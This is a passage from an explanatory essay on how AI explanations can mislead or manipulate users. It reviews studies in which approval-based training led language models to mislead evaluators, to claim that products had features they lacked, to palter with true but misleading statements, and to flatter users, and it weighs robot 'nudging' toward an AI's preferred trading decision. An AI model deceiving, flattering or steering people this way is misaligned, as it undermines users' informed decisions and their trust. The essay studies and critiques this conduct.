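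Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious flaws. During training, the software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the model that supplied the rewards saw no story at all. As a result, the story model could learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues restored the stories and switched to a newer model, training with the general ratings raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the other two models or repeat the human tests.

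Wen and colleagues therefore probably overestimated how much ordinary training teaches models to mislead. But Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that the incentive exists, and the flawed version still resembles some real situations. When a user asks for advice on something neither they nor the model can check, the user's rating can reflect little except how convincing the advice was.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a shopping assistant whose users could see only each product's price and had to ask about the product's features. When the assistant had no information about a feature the user wanted, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training for user satisfaction and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, it still claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before the training and 67.9% afterwards.

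The researchers also measured how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs, using the probability p that it assigns to a statement and whether it then claims the statement is true (y = 1) or false (y = 0):

indifference to truth = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

A score near 0 means that the assistant's claims depend closely on its beliefs. A consistent liar, who always claims the opposite of what it believes, would also score near 0. A score near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs, which matches the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit. Liang and colleagues found that training had left the assistant's beliefs mostly intact but made it less committed to reporting them.

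These were small models, and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction, before users could discover that the product was wrong. Rewarding satisfaction after people had tried the product would train the model better. But the paper also identifies a subtler problem called paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. For example, an adviser might mention a fund's strong past returns and leave out the risk. Training made paltering more frequent and more harmful, and asking models to reason step by step also made it more frequent. A user-aligned explanation does something close to paltering when it puts a real but minor factor first.

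Training a model on people's approval can also lead it to tailor its explanations, even if nobody designed it to. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes findings by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer responses that match their existing beliefs, and that training on these preferences sometimes makes models agree with users at the expense of truth. This happened with GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

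### The case for nudging

Some researchers defend steering people through explanations if it leads to better decisions. They borrow the idea of a nudge, which guides people towards a choice but leaves them free to make another. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) describes a robot that helped people trade in a simulated stock market. For each of 45 days, the system gave explanations for why the price might rise, stay level or fall. The robot could emphasise any of these explanations by raising its voice, swinging its arm and lighting up its eyes.

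Software trained on earlier participants' behaviour predicted how each pattern of emphasis would affect the user. The robot then chose the pattern, x, that would bring the user's decision, d, closest to the AI's:

choose x to minimise the average of |P(user chooses d, given x) − P(AI suggests d)|

The AI's own strategy would have earned 90,000 yen on a starting sum of one million yen, more than most participants made. The researchers sorted 51 participants into four groups by how they traded. The 16 who followed the AI most closely earned the most. Ten cautious people, who traded little and often ignored the AI, came second. Another 14 followed the AI but reacted too slowly to sudden changes. The remaining 11, who at first tended to do the opposite of what the AI suggested, did worst.

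This is weak evidence for nudging. The AI was better than most participants, so anyone who followed it closely was likely to do well, with or without the robot's gestures. The researchers defined the groups after the experiment and didn't test what happens when the AI gives bad advice. They hope that freedom of choice would let people escape the AI's mistakes, but a robot that emphasises whatever supports the AI's decision would emphasise the wrong reasons whenever that decision was wrong.

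The formula works for any target. A broker could replace the AI's best suggestion with whatever earns the most commission, and the AI would learn to emphasise different explanations. The method does not check whether the target is good for the user.

A nudge is easier to defend when the user has chosen it. Klenk leaves open whether manipulation is always wrong, and says some people might willingly adopt a health assistant that uses effective but manipulative tactics. Someone who asks an assistant to be strict about cigarettes has set the goal and can change it. The traders had agreed to get advice, but that doesn't mean they had agreed to let a system decide which reasons they should notice.

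### Disclosure and other safeguards

Yang and colleagues' participants wanted disclosure more than any other safeguard, but the experiment doesn't show that disclosure works, because they learned of the adjustment only after they had finished. The flat hunter would learn very little from a general label such as "personalised for you". It would help more if the assistant said that it put the commute first in its explanation because of the user's interests but chose the flat mainly for its price. A developer willing to disclose that might as well have the assistant put the price first.

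Klenk warns that defining manipulation as hidden influence makes disclosure look like a complete solution and leaves users to protect themselves. Disclosure may not remove the influence. For example, the smell of cookies at a house viewing can still sway buyers after the estate agent has explained why the cookies are there.

The system would prevent the problem if it first established which reasons mattered most and included them, in the right order, in every version of the explanation. Tailoring could then change only the wording, examples and background. A developer could test this by requesting explanations of the same recommendation for users with different priorities and checking that the main reasons stay the same. In the flat example, every user would read that price counted most, and the commuter could also read how long the journey takes.

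This is practical for a system that adds up known weights but much harder for a language model, because researchers can't yet reliably establish which reasons produced its answer. Even with a fixed core, the delivery can still vary. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) notes that the wording and tone of an explanation can affect how people see an AI system, and that the effect depends on traits such as age and personality. A system could therefore give everyone the same reasons and still choose the tone most likely to persuade each person.

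A developer could also give users access to the unadjusted explanation, but many wouldn't open it. Harvard's D3 research institute describes an experiment in which people decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real $10,000 loan. About 80% chose to see an AI system's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see how it had reached them. Someone who has already read a satisfying explanation has even less reason to look for another. Access would still help auditors and journalists, who could compare the two versions for thousands of users and find a pattern that no single user could see.

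### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban applies to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate rule covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

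Under the Act, distorting people's behaviour can be the aim of a technique or its effect, and according to the preamble, nobody needs to have intended the harm. This could matter for a system that has learned to mislead people through training on their approval, although lawyers may still argue about what "purposefully" requires.

The ban probably wouldn't cover any of the three tasks in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The adjusted explanations changed decisions about income and dating, but a wrong guess about either would rarely do significant harm. A wrong decision about a defendant could do significant harm, and the Act counts harm to other people as well as to the user. But in that task, the explanations changed only how people felt about the system. The ban would much more clearly cover a lender that used the same method to steer people into loans they couldn't repay.
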